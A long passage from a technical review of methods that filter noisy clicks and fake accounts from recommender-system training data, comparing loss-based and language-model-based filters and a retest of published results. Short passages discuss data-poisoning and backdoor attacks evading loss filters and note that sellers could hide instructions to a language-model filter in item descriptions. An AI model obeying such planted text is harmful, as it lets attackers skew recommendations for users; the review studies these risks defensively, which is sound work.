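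Evading a filter doesn't always weaken an attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the linear classifiers they studied, an attacker can concentrate the planted examples in a few places without losing effectiveness, as long as the filter's boundary stays fixed and has a suitably regular shape. These studies contain no comparable result for recommenders, and the losses measured there suggest that filters at least force attackers to give up some effectiveness to avoid detection.

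### Evidence outside the ratings

Besides ratings, a platform may know an account's IP address, registration details and social connections. An attacker who can imitate a normal rating history may find these harder to fake. Both Fang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues mention such evidence, but they couldn't test it because they had only public rating data.

Wang and Du tested a weak form of the idea. They gave each fake profile user attributes of the kind MovieLens records, such as age, and attacked recommenders that use those attributes. For the target on which the attack worked best, FAP, which uses only ratings, caught at most 20% of the fakes in the new versions. A general outlier detector that also used the attributes had an AUROC between 0.26 and 0.30.

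Wang and Du treat a low AUROC as a sign of good concealment, but a score well below 0.5 means that the fakes usually looked less unusual than genuine users. A detector that looked for suspiciously typical accounts would have scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on the same data. This detector would be hard to use as a filter, since it would also flag the most typical genuine users, but the fakes were still distinguishable.

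The attack also barely worked on one of the recommenders that used attributes, and it failed on recommenders that used only ratings. More importantly, anyone can type in an age or an occupation, so the experiment shows little about evidence that takes money or time to forge. A fair test would give the filter payment records or months of login history and give the attacker a budget for faking them.

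## Experiments that drop honest noise by training loss

Honest noise doesn't adapt to a filter, but it is harder to label than a planted attack because no one records which clicks were mistakes. Researchers usually infer the mistakes from what the user did next, such as leaving an article immediately or giving a purchase a low rating.

### Training with and without the bad interactions

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment that motivated much of the later work, reported in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*. Their Adressa dataset holds 419,491 clicks on articles from a Norwegian newspaper, with reading times, and their Amazon-book dataset holds 2.7 million book purchases, with ratings. They counted a click as bad if the reader left in under 10 seconds, and a purchase as bad if the buyer rated it below 3 out of 5.

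They then trained NeuMF, a recommender that combines matrix factorisation with a small neural network, once on all the interactions and once without the bad ones. They tested both versions on the same data, which contained only good interactions.

| Dataset | Share labelled bad | Recall@20 without them | Recall@20 with them | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa | 59% | 0.4040 | 0.3081 | 24% |
| Amazon-book | 7% | 0.0293 | 0.0265 | 10% |

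The test favours the cleaned data, because the same rule decided what counted as good in training and in testing. A model trained only on long reads should be better at predicting long reads, even if reading time depends mostly on the length of the article. The experiment therefore shows that short reads predict long ones poorly, which is a weaker claim than that short reads are mistakes. Wang and colleagues also assume that bad interactions are a minority of the data, which isn't true of Adressa under their own definition.

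Most logs contain no ratings or reading times, so the researchers looked for a sign of noise in the training process itself.

### Why loss is informative early in training

When NeuMF was trained on all the Adressa clicks, the bad clicks had clearly higher losses than the good ones in the first 1,000 steps. By the end of training, the losses of the two groups were nearly the same.

Their explanation is that a model first learns patterns that many interactions share. A bad click tends to be on an article similar to those the reader ignores, so learning from the rest of the data lowers the predicted probability of that click. Later, a model with enough parameters can also memorise individual exceptions. Loss is therefore most useful as a sign of noise early in training, before the model has memorised the bad clicks.

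Gao, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Guided Learning to Denoise for Robust Recommendation*, tried to find the point in training when the model starts memorising noise rapidly. They count an interaction as memorised if, in most of the recent passes through the data, the item ranks in the user's top N, where N is the number of items that user has interacted with. As training continues, precision (the share of memorised interactions that are genuine) falls and recall (the share of genuine interactions that are memorised) rises. The two are equal when the number of memorised interactions equals the number of genuine interactions in the whole dataset. From that point, the method uses the memorised interactions to guide the weighting of all the rest. With a million interactions and an estimated noise rate of 20%, it would do so once the model had memorised 800,000.

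The noise rate comes from fitting two overlapping bell curves to the losses and treating the curve with higher losses as noise. The estimate therefore depends on mistakes having higher losses.

### Dropping and down-weighting

Wang and colleagues turned the observation into two rules. Truncated loss ignores the recorded interactions with the highest losses at each training step. The share it ignores starts at zero, because an untrained model can't tell good from bad, and then grows to a ceiling:

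drop rate at step T = min(αT, maximum)

With α = 0.00002 and a maximum of 20%, the rule drops 5% of recorded interactions at step 2,500 and 20% from step 10,000 onwards.

Reweighted loss keeps every interaction but multiplies its loss by p^β, where p is the predicted probability that the user likes the item. Setting β to 0 gives plain training, and a higher β reduces the influence of poorly predicted interactions. For items the user didn't interact with, the weight is (1 − p)^β.

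Suppose someone has watched five films, and the model's predictions for them are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. Truncation drops the worst fifth, and reweighting uses β = 0.2:

| Prediction | Plain loss | Loss after truncation | Weight | Loss after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.17 |
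| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| Total | 5.76 | 2.76 | | 3.85 |

In plain training, the last film accounts for 52% of the total loss. Reweighting reduces its share to 43%, and truncation reduces it to zero. The film may have been a misclick, or it may be the one opera recording that a fan of thrillers loves, and its loss is the same in both cases. If the film at 0.2 was the mistake, truncation has removed the wrong film.

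### What the two rules achieved

The researchers tested both rules on Adressa, Amazon-book and Yelp reviews. Averaged over all datasets and measures, truncation improved NeuMF by 13.0% over plain training, and reweighting improved it by 14.4%. For GMF, a simpler form of matrix factorisation, the gains were 8.1% with truncation and 5.1% with reweighting. For CDAE, which already adds random noise to its input to make the model more robust, they were 5.4% with truncation and 2.5% with reweighting.

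On Adressa, truncation raised NeuMF's Recall@20 from 0.3081 to 0.3158 and reweighting raised it to 0.3172, both less than a tenth of the way to the 0.4040 achieved by training on clean data. On NDCG@20, however, the two rules recovered about two thirds or more of the gap. They apparently moved good articles up the list more than they brought new ones into it.

On Amazon, removing every bad purchase raised NeuMF's Recall@20 by about 11%, but truncation raised its Recall@50 by 18% and reweighting by 23%. This is puzzling because a method that estimates from training loss which purchases are bad shouldn't beat perfect removal, though the comparison is rough because the lists have different lengths.

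With GMF on this dataset, truncation dropped nearly half of the bad purchases, but only about 10% of what it dropped was bad. The researchers conclude that removing noise is worth the loss of many clean examples. However, part of the gain may have nothing to do with noise, since ignoring difficult examples changes how a model trains even on clean data. Training with the same number of purchases dropped at random would have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers compared truncation with random dropping only on how many bad purchases each one caught, where truncation was about twice as precise.

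The best maximum drop rate was between 10% and 30%, and performance fell sharply above 40%. A platform would have to tune the rate for its own data, probably without a clean test set.

### Looking for better signs of a mistake

High loss can also come from an unusual taste, a temporary fluctuation in training or a user who is hard to predict. Later methods try to separate these cases from mistaken feedback.

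In *Learning Robust Recommenders through Cross-Model Agreement*, Wang, Jose and colleagues (2022) use disagreement between models. They trained four recommenders on MovieLens 100K, treating every rating as a positive interaction, and compared their like-or-dislike predictions. The models disagreed much more often about films rated 1 or 2 than about films rated 4 or 5. Even two copies of one model trained from different random starting points showed this pattern.

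Their method, DeCA, trains the main model f alongside a simpler model g:

loss = misfit to the log + α × KL(g‖f) + (1 − α) × KL(f‖g)

KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The simpler model has less capacity to memorise exceptions, so penalising disagreement discourages the main model from memorising them too. The misfit term allows for the possibility that a user clicked on something they disliked. A variant called DeCA(p) replaces g with a copy of the main model that has already been trained from a different random start.

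There is some evidence that DeCA finds real differences in preference. It is trained without the star ratings, but its estimated probability that an interaction is genuine rises with the rating. Disagreement between models is still an imperfect sign of noise, because two models could agree about a mistake that many users make, such as clicking on whatever is at the top of a page, and might well disagree about a genuine but rare taste.

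*Double Correction Framework for Denoising Recommendation* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps loss as the criterion but measures it more carefully. A genuine click can have a high loss in one pass through the data and a low one in the next, so the method, DCF, averages each click's loss over several passes. It also limits the effect of extreme values by replacing each loss ℓ with log(1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2), which leaves a loss of 0.1 almost unchanged but reduces a loss of 10 to 4.1.

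DCF then subtracts an allowance that gives doubtful interactions another chance:

allowance = σ² × (i + σ² log(2i)/i²) / (d − σ²)

Here i is the number of passes so far and d is the number of times the method has kept the interaction. With σ² = 0.5 and 20 passes, an interaction kept every time gets an allowance of 0.51, while one kept only five times gets 2.22. The theory is that difficult but genuine clicks have more variable losses than mistaken ones. But the researchers tune σ² as a setting, so the allowance mostly reflects how often the method has already dropped the interaction.

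Putting the rescued interactions back into truncated training improved the recommendations, while putting back the same number of randomly chosen dropped interactions made them worse. This is good evidence that the search finds useful examples better than random selection does.

DCF relabels the few interactions with the highest adjusted losses from 1 to 0 instead of deleting them. This avoids making an already sparse table sparser. But if the original label was right, relabeling does more harm than deletion, because the model learns that the user dislikes something they like.

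### Comparing each user with themselves

A single loss threshold for everyone penalises people whose tastes are hard to predict. In *Personalized Denoising Implicit Feedback for Robust Recommender System* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues added random interactions to MIND, a news dataset, and compared the losses of original and added clicks. With added noise equal to 30% of the original clicks, about 20% of the original clicks fell in the range where the two groups' losses overlapped. When they compared losses separately for each user, only 4% did.

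Added clicks are probably easier to identify than natural mistakes. A random article is likely to be far from a reader's interests, but readers can only misclick on what a site shows them, and a recommender tends to show articles close to their interests.

Their method, PLD, draws a small pool at random from a user's history and picks one interaction from the pool to train on:

chance of picking an interaction ∝ exp(−loss/τ)

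With the five films from the earlier example in the pool and τ = 1, the film at 0.9 has a 38% chance of being drawn and the film at 0.05 has a 2% chance. PLD worked more steadily with τ at 0.1 or below. At 0.1, the film at 0.9 has a 92% chance, and the two least expected films together have less than a one-in-a-million chance, so the rule nearly deletes them in a pool like this.

Zhang and colleagues object that a fixed drop rate removes good data even from users who never misclick, and they designed PLD to avoid this. But PLD will still rarely select such a user's highest-loss interaction while the pool contains items with lower loss.

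EARD, the method presented in *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback*, takes nearly the opposite view of users with high losses. It treats a high average loss as a sign that the user browses aimlessly, or that the item is clickbait. Each interaction gets a weight made of three factors:

weight = rank of its own loss × reliability of the user × reliability of the item

The first factor runs from 0 to 1 and is highest where the loss is lowest. EARD also ranks users and items by average loss and gives those with the lowest averages the highest reliability. Using ranks prevents a few very large losses from distorting the weights. But a user with consistent, unusual tastes may also have a high average loss, and EARD would then reduce the influence of that person's whole history.

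### Modelling errors instead of deleting them

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Recommenders from Noisy Implicit Feedback via GMM-Weighted Bayesian Transition Matrix*, keep all the data and estimate how often the log is wrong. A transition matrix lists the probability of each recorded value given each true one. Suppose users click on 80% of the items they like and 10% of those they don't. If the model thinks a user has a 30% chance of liking an item, the expected chance of a click is

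0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

Training compares this 0.31 with the log. After a click, the chance that the user likes the item rises to 0.24/0.31, or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance that the click was a mistake.

The error rates can vary across user-item pairs. The method, RGBT, estimates them by treating the model's most confident predictions as true labels and comparing them with the log. It gives more weight to predictions that look reliable, based on the predicted score and how many of the item's other users share interests with this user. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the log alone can't identify the error rates, so the method needs an additional assumption. The trusted predictions also come from a model trained on the noisy data, so an error the model has already learned could be treated as a true label.

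### How large the gains are

These figures come from the papers that introduced the methods. Each row gives one large and one small gain over plain training, using the same measure. LightGCN is a recommender that represents users and items as a graph, and MF is plain matrix factorisation.

| Method | Measure | Large gain | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCA(p) | Recall@20 | NeuMF on MovieLens: 0.103 to 0.120 (+17%) | CDAE on Adressa: 0.317 to 0.320 (+1%) |
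| DCF | Recall@5 | NeuMF on MovieLens: 0.0439 to 0.0513 (+17%) | LightGCN on Adressa: 0.1236 to 0.1258 (+2%) |
| PLD | Recall@20 | MF on MIND: 0.0658 to 0.0769 (+17%) | LightGCN on Gowalla check-ins: 0.1553 to 0.1580 (+2%) |
| EARD | NDCG@50 | NeuMF on Yelp: 0.0332 to 0.0536 (+61%) | CDAE on MovieLens: 0.3656 to 0.3900 (+7%) |
| RGBT | Recall@50 | LightGCN on Adressa: 0.2604 to 0.4177 (+60%) | GMF on Adressa: 0.2544 to 0.2546 (+0.1%) |

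Plain training is a weak baseline, and the gains are smaller against stronger ones. PLD's gain on MIND was 17% over plain training but 7% over the best competing method, reweighted loss. EARD's gain was 61% over plain training but 27% over UDT, which separates a user's willingness to choose an item from the act of choosing it. UDT also beat EARD with GMF on Amazon-book. On MovieLens, DeCA(p) still beat the averaged predictions of two ordinary NeuMF models, which had a Recall@20 of 0.108, but by less than it beat plain training.

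RGBT's 60% gain partly reflects a weak baseline. Plain LightGCN reached a Recall@50 of 0.2604 on Adressa, while plain NeuMF reached 0.3628 in the same experiments. A platform could have got most of RGBT's improvement by switching from LightGCN to plain NeuMF.

Truncated loss fared much worse in some later papers than in the original one. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it reduced MF's Recall@20 on MIND from 0.0658 to 0.0359 when used with BPR, a loss which only trains the model to score a clicked item higher than an unclicked one. With the kind of loss it was designed for, truncation improved recall slightly, from 0.0585 to 0.0612. A platform can't safely add this filter without checking which loss its recommender uses.

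In tests by He and colleagues, truncation and other denoising methods often failed to beat plain training on MovieLens. They attribute this to sparse data, but MovieLens was by far the densest of their three datasets. A more likely reason is that many of the "noisy" interactions there are informative. Someone who watches a science-fiction film and gives it two stars may still like science fiction. In EARD's tests on a larger MovieLens dataset, any interaction with a rating of 3 or below was labeled as noise, and these made up 48% of the total.

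Some comparisons also seem to mix results from different experiments. EARD's table lists 16 scores for CDAE with truncated and reweighted loss on Yelp and Amazon-book, and all 16 match the 2020 paper to four decimal places. The scores for plain CDAE don't match, so the two papers' set-ups probably differed. This doesn't settle whether the gains hold when every method gets the same data and tuning.

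### Why coordinated fakes can pass

These methods mostly rely on mistakes being hard to learn. A misclick pairs one person with one unsuitable item, and few other interactions support it. But an attacker who repeats the same pattern across 50 accounts gives the model 50 examples that support one another, so the model may learn the pattern quickly.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tested nine backdoor attacks, which plant training examples so that a hidden trigger makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. In all nine, the average loss fell much faster on planted examples than on clean ones, and it fell fastest for the strongest attacks. The experiments in *BackdoorBench* (2024) suggest that this happens because all the planted examples push the model towards the same answer, so their effects add up, while clean examples push it towards many different answers. An exception in those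 experiments was BadNets, an attack whose examples the model learned more slowly than clean ones but still learned well in the end.

These experiments didn't involve recommenders, but Mu and colleagues found the same pattern in one. Early in training, its loss fell faster on fake profiles than on genuine data.

Truncation could make an attack stronger if the model learns the fake interactions early. Suppose 50 of 1,000 interactions are fake and the model has already learned them well. Dropping the 200 interactions with the highest losses then removes only genuine ones, and the fake share rises from 5% to 6.25%. Starting truncation gradually makes this more likely, because almost nothing is dropped while the model is learning the fakes.

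The later criteria have similar weaknesses. EARD will rate fake accounts as reliable if their average losses are low. PLD compares interactions only within one account, so it cannot detect that the whole account is fake. DeCA would fail if its two models agreed about a planted pattern, which may happen if the pattern is strong enough for both to learn.

Deleting low-loss interactions instead isn't safe either. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* notes that some planted examples keep high losses and that many clean ones reach low losses later in training. Mu and colleagues had the same problem when they deleted low-loss examples from a recommender's training data.

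Few experiments test these methods directly against fake accounts. The main experiments on truncated loss, DeCA, DCF, PLD, EARD and RGBT use natural noise or random errors instead. *LoRec* (2024) tests two other denoising methods, StDenoise and CL4SRec, against fake accounts in recommenders that predict a person's next item. Koh and colleagues ran the closest test of a high-loss filter, using text classifiers, and attackers who planned around the filter got past it.

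## Experiments that judge interactions with text and language models

Training loss alone can't separate a misclick from an unusual taste, but text about the items might help. Suppose someone who buys only crime novels also buys a textbook on forensic science. The purchases may look unrelated in a sparse log, but anyone who reads the descriptions will see the link, and a large language model may detect it too. The text doesn't record what the user intended, so filters that rely on it have to assume that the description of a genuinely chosen item will fit those of the user's other items.

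### Flagging items that don't fit a history

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4DSR*, clean the data for sequential recommenders, which predict a person's next item from the order of the earlier ones. They began by asking Llama3-8B, a small language model, to find the noise in 50 histories. GPT-4 judged more than 40% of the answers to be nonsensical. Llama often labelled every item as noise or named items that didn't exist. Current models would probably do much better, but the researchers solved the problem by training Llama for the task:

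1. Take 5,000 histories and replace one item in each with a random one.
2. Train the language model to name the intruder and the item it replaced.
3. For each item in a real history, calculate the probability that the model would name it as the intruder, and flag the item if the probability is above a threshold.
4. Ask the model for a more suitable item, find the closest match in the catalogue, and put it in place of the flagged one. Change at most one to three items per history.

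Step 3 uses only the first token (a word or part of a word) of each title to save time. Wang and colleagues argue that the first token usually identifies the item within a history. This seems doubtful for films, since many titles begin with "The".

In one user's history of mostly dramas, romances and comedies, the model gave *Escape from the Planet of the Apes* a 97% probability of being noise and suggested *The Man from Snowy River* instead. The paper presents this as a success, but nobody asked the viewer, who may have enjoyed the film.

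The researchers tested the method on Amazon data for video games, toys and films. It raised the NDCG@20 of SASRec, a standard sequential recommender, by 5% to 9%, and by 9% to 16% after they replaced about 10% of all items with random ones. The method also identified the random items more accurately than two older methods did, but it had trained on the same kind of noise.

On the original data, deleting the flagged items without replacing them made recommendations worse than leaving them in. NDCG@20 fell from 0.0299 to 0.0241 on games and from 0.0190 to 0.0185 on toys. Deletion helped only when random items had been added to the data, and then only slightly. The benefit on the original data therefore came from the replacements, so the recommender was learning from purchases nobody had made. Either many of the flagged items were informative, or histories of about 11 items are too short to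 lose any.

### Separating hard interactions from noise

In *Hard vs. Noise*, Song, Chao and Liu (2026) try to protect "hard" interactions, which are genuine but difficult to predict. They show that hard and noisy examples have similar losses throughout training. The comparison is partly artificial because the researchers constructed the noisy examples. According to the extended version, *Hard vs. Noise* (2025), for this comparison they took items that users had really chosen and treated them as unwanted.

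Their method, LLMHNI, works as follows:

1. A trained recommender picks out doubtful pairs of users and items. These are recorded interactions that it predicts poorly and unrecorded ones that it strongly expects.
2. GPT-4o rates each pair's relevance as high, medium or low. It does this once from a written profile of the user and once from descriptions of other items the user chose.
3. A pair with two high ratings counts as hard, and every other pair counts as noise.
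4. The method makes a second copy of the interaction graph, without the noise and with the hard pairs added. It then trains the recommender to represent users and items similarly in both graphs.

Step 3 is strict, since a single "medium" is enough to make a real purchase count as noise. Step 4 softens this by keeping the original graph in use, so a wrong rating weakens an interaction without deleting it. LLMHNI also uses text to choose which unclicked items the recommender should learn to rank lower, avoiding ones the user would probably like. *Large Language Model Enhanced Hard Sample Identification for Denoising Recommendation* (2024) describes an earlier method, LLMHD, which also uses a language model to score doubtful examples.

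Song and colleagues don't measure how often GPT-4o's ratings were right. Before the experiments, they also removed every Amazon and Yelp interaction with a rating below 3. Earlier studies used these low ratings to label interactions as mistakes, so removing them eliminated the most obvious way to check the filter.

### Making labelled mistakes with simulated users

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, get around the lack of labels by manufacturing mistakes:

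1. A language model reads descriptions of the items that each of about 1,000 real users chose, and writes a profile of each user.
2. A recommender offers each simulated user a list of new items. The language model picks some of them for a poor reason, which can be a random misclick, passing curiosity, a catchy title, an item's popularity or its high position in the list.
3. The language model also picks near misses, which resemble the user's interests but wouldn't satisfy them. A smaller model, the recogniser, tries to identify these, and the language model uses the results to make the next batch harder.
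4. The recogniser trains on the simulated clicks, labelled as noise, and on the same users' real interactions, labelled as clean.
5. The recogniser scores every interaction in the full log, and the filter removes those above a threshold.

Step 4 teaches the recogniser that real interactions are clean, but some of them must be mistakes, or there would be no need for a filter. This may do little harm if mistakes are rare, but the recogniser learns to tell simulated clicks from real ones, which is a different task from telling mistakes from sincere choices.

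The type of simulated noise made a large difference. When the researchers used randomly chosen items instead of the five kinds of poor choice, the filter made recommendations worse. On the book dataset Book-Crossing, Recall@10 was 0.0667 with plain training, 0.0537 with the random items and 0.1084 with the full method. This might also help explain why LLM4DSR's deletions made results worse, since that method learned from random replacements.

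Better recommendations don't prove that the simulated mistakes resemble real ones. None of the studies in this section compares simulated noise with noise that real users confirmed. Li and colleagues added noisy interactions equal to 5% to 20% of the data, but they measured only the resulting recommendations, not how many of the added interactions the recogniser found. The star ratings in MovieLens could have provided a rough check, as they did for DeCA. A better test would be to ask people about their own clicks, as Kuaishou does with its videos, and see whether the recogniser flags the ones they regret.

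### How much recommendations improved, and at what cost

The table compares each method with plain training and with the best competing method in the same experiments. For LLM4DSR, the scores are NDCG@20 with SASRec, and the best competitor was CL4SRec, which trains on altered copies of each history and uses no language model. For the other two methods, the scores are Recall@20 with LightGCN, and the best competitor was LLaRD, which uses a language model to generate knowledge about users' preferences.

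| Method | Dataset | Plain training | With the method | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4DSR | Amazon games | 0.0299 | 0.0315 | 0.0331 |
| LLM4DSR | Amazon toys | 0.0190 | 0.0208 | 0.0201 |
| LLM4DSR | Amazon films | 0.0468 | 0.0505 | 0.0492 |
| LLMHNI | Amazon books | 0.1415 | 0.2040 | 0.2028 |
| LLMHNI | Yelp | 0.1011 | 0.1594 | 0.1574 |
| LLMHNI | Steam games | 0.1317 | 0.1646 | 0.1631 |
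| ANCHOR | DBbook2014 | 0.2894 | 0.3322 | 0.3157 |
| ANCHOR | Book-Crossing | 0.0915 | 0.1402 | 0.1192 |
| ANCHOR | MovieLens-1M | 0.2442 | 0.2866 | 0.2794 |

LLMHNI and ANCHOR improved on plain LightGCN by 15% to 58%. Truncated loss, which uses no text, gained 2.5% to 20% in the same tests. This is fairly good evidence that text adds something useful, but weaker evidence that the methods found bad clicks, because plain LightGCN doesn't use the text. RLMRec, which gives the recommender language-model encodings of the text without deleting interactions, gained 13% on Amazon books. LLMHNI's recall also dropped from 0.2040 to 0.1799 when it chose unclicked items at random, so part of its gain came from how it chooses those items.

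Only Song and colleagues report running times. On Amazon books, each pass through the data took 7.0 seconds with LLMHNI and 1.0 second with plain training. These times exclude the GPT-4o ratings, which are probably the main expense on a large platform. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that LLM4DSR needs more computation than older methods, and suggest transferring its ability to a smaller model. ANCHOR should need less computation to scale up, because the language model simulates only about 1,000 users and the small recogniser does the rest of the work.

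### Reading histories for signs of fraud

*LoRec* describes a defence against fake accounts in sequential recommenders. The researchers give Llama 2 a user's list of items and ask how likely it is that the user is a fraudster. They take the model's internal representation of the history, rather than its written answer, and train a smaller classifier to combine it with information from the recommender. The classifier learns from known fakes, equal in number to 10% of all users, and treats everyone in the log as genuine. At regular intervals, the defence reweights users rather than removing them, reducing the influence of those with above-average suspicion scores and increasing everyone else's.

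In the tests, fake accounts equal to 1% of users promoted five very unpopular items. On Amazon arts and crafts products, a bandwagon attack put the average target into 4.1% of users' top-50 lists without a defence and 0.44% with LoRec. LoRec also cut the reach of the optimised attack by Huang and colleagues from 2.0% to 0.44%. The classifier had seen known fakes only from bandwagon attacks, and the language model contributed more against the optimised attack. Recommendations on a news dataset stayed about as accurate as before. The paper doesn't report how many genuine users lost influence, but some must, even when there is no attack, because some users will always score above average.

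Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticShield*, remove users outright. A cheap first stage selects accounts that closely resemble another account or that favour unpopular items. A language model then reads the titles and descriptions in each selected history and decides whether the user is real. With 6,040 genuine users and about 60 fakes on MovieLens-1M, the average results over six attacks were:

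| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine users removed |
|---|---|---|
| FAP, which uses no text | 57 | 96 |
| Llama-3-70B, without extra training | 56 | 43 |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for the task | 60 | 4 |

The small model, trained on the same six attacks, also caught 97% to 100% of the fakes from two attacks it had never seen, across three datasets. These strong results suggest that a platform wouldn't need a large model. However, none of the attackers tried to make their fake histories look coherent. A segment attack, which gives top ratings to famous horror films, would produce coherent histories automatically, but the test didn't include one. The language model only reads accounts that fail the first stage, so an attacker could also aim to pass that stage. The study reports that recommendations stayed accurate, but not how often the targeted items still appeared in people's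 lists.

A language model can read the same history to look for both fake accounts and honest mistakes, but the two produce different patterns, and a filter built for one can miss the other. In the LoRec experiments on Amazon games, two methods built to handle honest mistakes increased the reach of the bandwagon attack from 0.90% of top-50 lists to 1.11% and 1.17%, although they reduced the reach of a random attack. As of early December 2026, ANCHOR appears to be the newest language-model filter for honest mistakes, and nobody seems to have published a test of a single filter that removes both these and fake accounts.

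### Invented reasons, famous items and planted text

Language models can give convincing reasons that are false. LLM4DSR reduces this risk by using probabilities instead of written answers, while LLMHNI requires two high ratings and trains on randomly thinned copies of the graph. SemanticShield's training penalises explanations that contradict the verdict. These safeguards make the judgements more consistent, but they can still be wrong about why somebody clicked. For example, a toy may fit the buyer's history perfectly even though it was bought for a nephew.

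Language models' training data also contains far more about famous items than about obscure ones, so the models may judge obscure items less accurately. The papers don't report their filters' errors by item popularity, so the size of this problem is unknown. It matters more for SemanticShield, because its first stage singles out people who favour unpopular items.

The models may also have seen the test data. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) reports that models from the Llama and OpenAI families have memorised MovieLens-1M, possibly including the interactions that researchers hide for testing. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites memorisation rates of 12.9% for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 80.76% for GPT-4. But *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender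 Systems* (2025) reports that three models, given all but the last of a user's interactions, named the last one at most 0.22% of the time on MovieLens-1M and never on the book and beauty datasets. The studies may measure different things, since a model can memorise the list of films without memorising which users watched them.

Leaked data doesn't always raise scores. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, trained a language model on a tenth of a test dataset mixed with six unrelated ones, then built seven recommenders on it. Over two test datasets, accuracy rose in six of the 14 comparisons and fell in eight, with changes from −12.5% to +7.0%. They didn't test filters, and the papers on the filters don't address leakage. LLM4DSR seems particularly vulnerable to it, because a model that had memorised a user's purchases could insert the hidden test item as a "replacement".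 Testing on a private log, or on data newer than the language model, would show whether leakage affects the filters' results.

Text also gives attackers something new to manipulate. Sellers write many product descriptions, so a seller could describe an item as suitable for almost everyone, or hide instructions to the language model there. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that inserting particular tokens into a prompt can change a model's behaviour even when the meaning stays the same. None of the filter experiments includes an attacker who can edit item text. A platform could show the filter only text it controls, such as genre and brand, but the filter would then lose much of the detail that makes text useful.

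## Retests of published filters under equal conditions

Most of the reported gains from filtering honest noise come from the papers that introduced the filters, and each used its own settings, comparison methods and definition of noise. In *Are We Really Making Recommendations Robust?*, Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2025) tested six methods side by side and found that none was consistently best. They also found a fault in how researchers decide when to stop training, which may have distorted many earlier comparisons.

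### The common test

The six methods were reweighted loss, truncated loss, DeCA, DeCA(p), DCF and UDT. The researchers set out to train GMF, NeuMF, CDAE and LightGCN on MovieLens 100K, Adressa and Yelp with each method and with plain training, a total of 84 combinations. They ran 73, because DeCA and DeCA(p) needed too much memory for Yelp and DCF was hard to adapt to CDAE. They ran each combination with three random seeds, or two on Yelp.

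Ratings below 3 and visits under 10 seconds counted as noise. By this definition, noise made up about 16% of interactions on MovieLens and Yelp and 61% on Adressa.

The methods didn't all get the same tuning. Zeng and colleagues used the original authors' settings where they could find them. They had to search for settings for truncated and reweighted loss on MovieLens, while UDT ran with its default settings on every dataset. Truncated and reweighted loss were the best filters on MovieLens, and UDT did poorly there. The tuning may explain part of that difference.

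### Choosing when to stop

Training for too long can make a recommender worse, so researchers set aside some interactions as validation data, measure the loss on them during training, and keep the version of the model with the lowest loss.

Studies in this field usually validate models on noisy data and test them on clean data. *Denoising Diffusion Recommender Model* (2024), which presents a different kind of recommender, describes the same setup. This is reasonable because a platform wouldn't normally know which validation clicks were mistakes. But the model with the lowest loss on noisy data may not perform best on clean data.

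Suppose the validation data has eight good interactions and two bad ones. An early model gives each good one a probability of 0.6 and each bad one 0.4. A later model separates them much better, giving each good one 0.75 and each bad one 0.05.

| Model | Loss on the eight good | Loss on the two bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.09 | 1.83 | 5.92 |
| Later | 2.30 | 5.99 | 8.29 |

The later model is better, but its total loss is higher than the early model's because it correctly gives the two bad clicks low scores.

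Zeng and colleagues trained DCF with LightGCN on MovieLens and found that the validation loss reached its lowest point while the model was still undertrained, then rose together with the test accuracy. In many earlier papers, training stopped after at most 10 passes through the data. On MovieLens, almost all the models were still improving after 10 passes, and LightGCN was still improving after 300.

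To fix this, they discard the 20% of validation interactions with the highest loss and choose the stopping point using the rest. In the example above, this removes the two bad clicks and leaves losses of 4.09 and 2.30, so this rule selects the later model. The rule is also a filter that relies on the small-loss assumption, but its mistakes do less harm because all the training data stays in use.

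The rule could also work for a reason unrelated to noise. Models often become overconfident late in training, so a few wrong predictions produce huge losses even while the rankings improve. Discarding the highest losses would help with that even on clean data. Repeating the experiment with a clean validation set would help distinguish between these explanations, but Zeng and colleagues don't report such a test.

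### What happened to the filters' advantage

The table shows NDCG@20. "Best filter" means whichever of the six methods scored highest on the test data. This overstates how well filtering would work for a platform, which would have to choose a method without seeing those scores.

| Dataset | Recommender | Plain training | Best filter | Plain training, new stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | GMF | 0.0738 | 0.0794 (reweighted loss) | 0.0826 |
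| MovieLens | NeuMF | 0.0728 | 0.0816 (reweighted loss) | 0.0823 |
| MovieLens | CDAE | 0.0727 | 0.0791 (reweighted loss) | 0.0801 |
| MovieLens | LightGCN | 0.0858 | 0.0907 (truncated loss) | 0.0915 |
| Adressa | GMF | 0.1233 | 0.1234 (truncated loss) | 0.1148 |
| Adressa | NeuMF | 0.1746 | 0.1809 (DeCA) | 0.1734 |
| Adressa | CDAE | 0.1776 | 0.1818 (UDT) | 0.1776 |
| Adressa | LightGCN | 0.1281 | 0.1299 (UDT) | 0.1171 |
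| Yelp | GMF | 0.0245 | 0.0316 (DCF) | 0.0240 |
| Yelp | NeuMF | 0.0201 | 0.0271 (DCF) | 0.0192 |
| Yelp | CDAE | 0.0323 | 0.0400 (UDT) | 0.0322 |
| Yelp | LightGCN | 0.0302 | 0.0321 (DCF) | 0.0311 |

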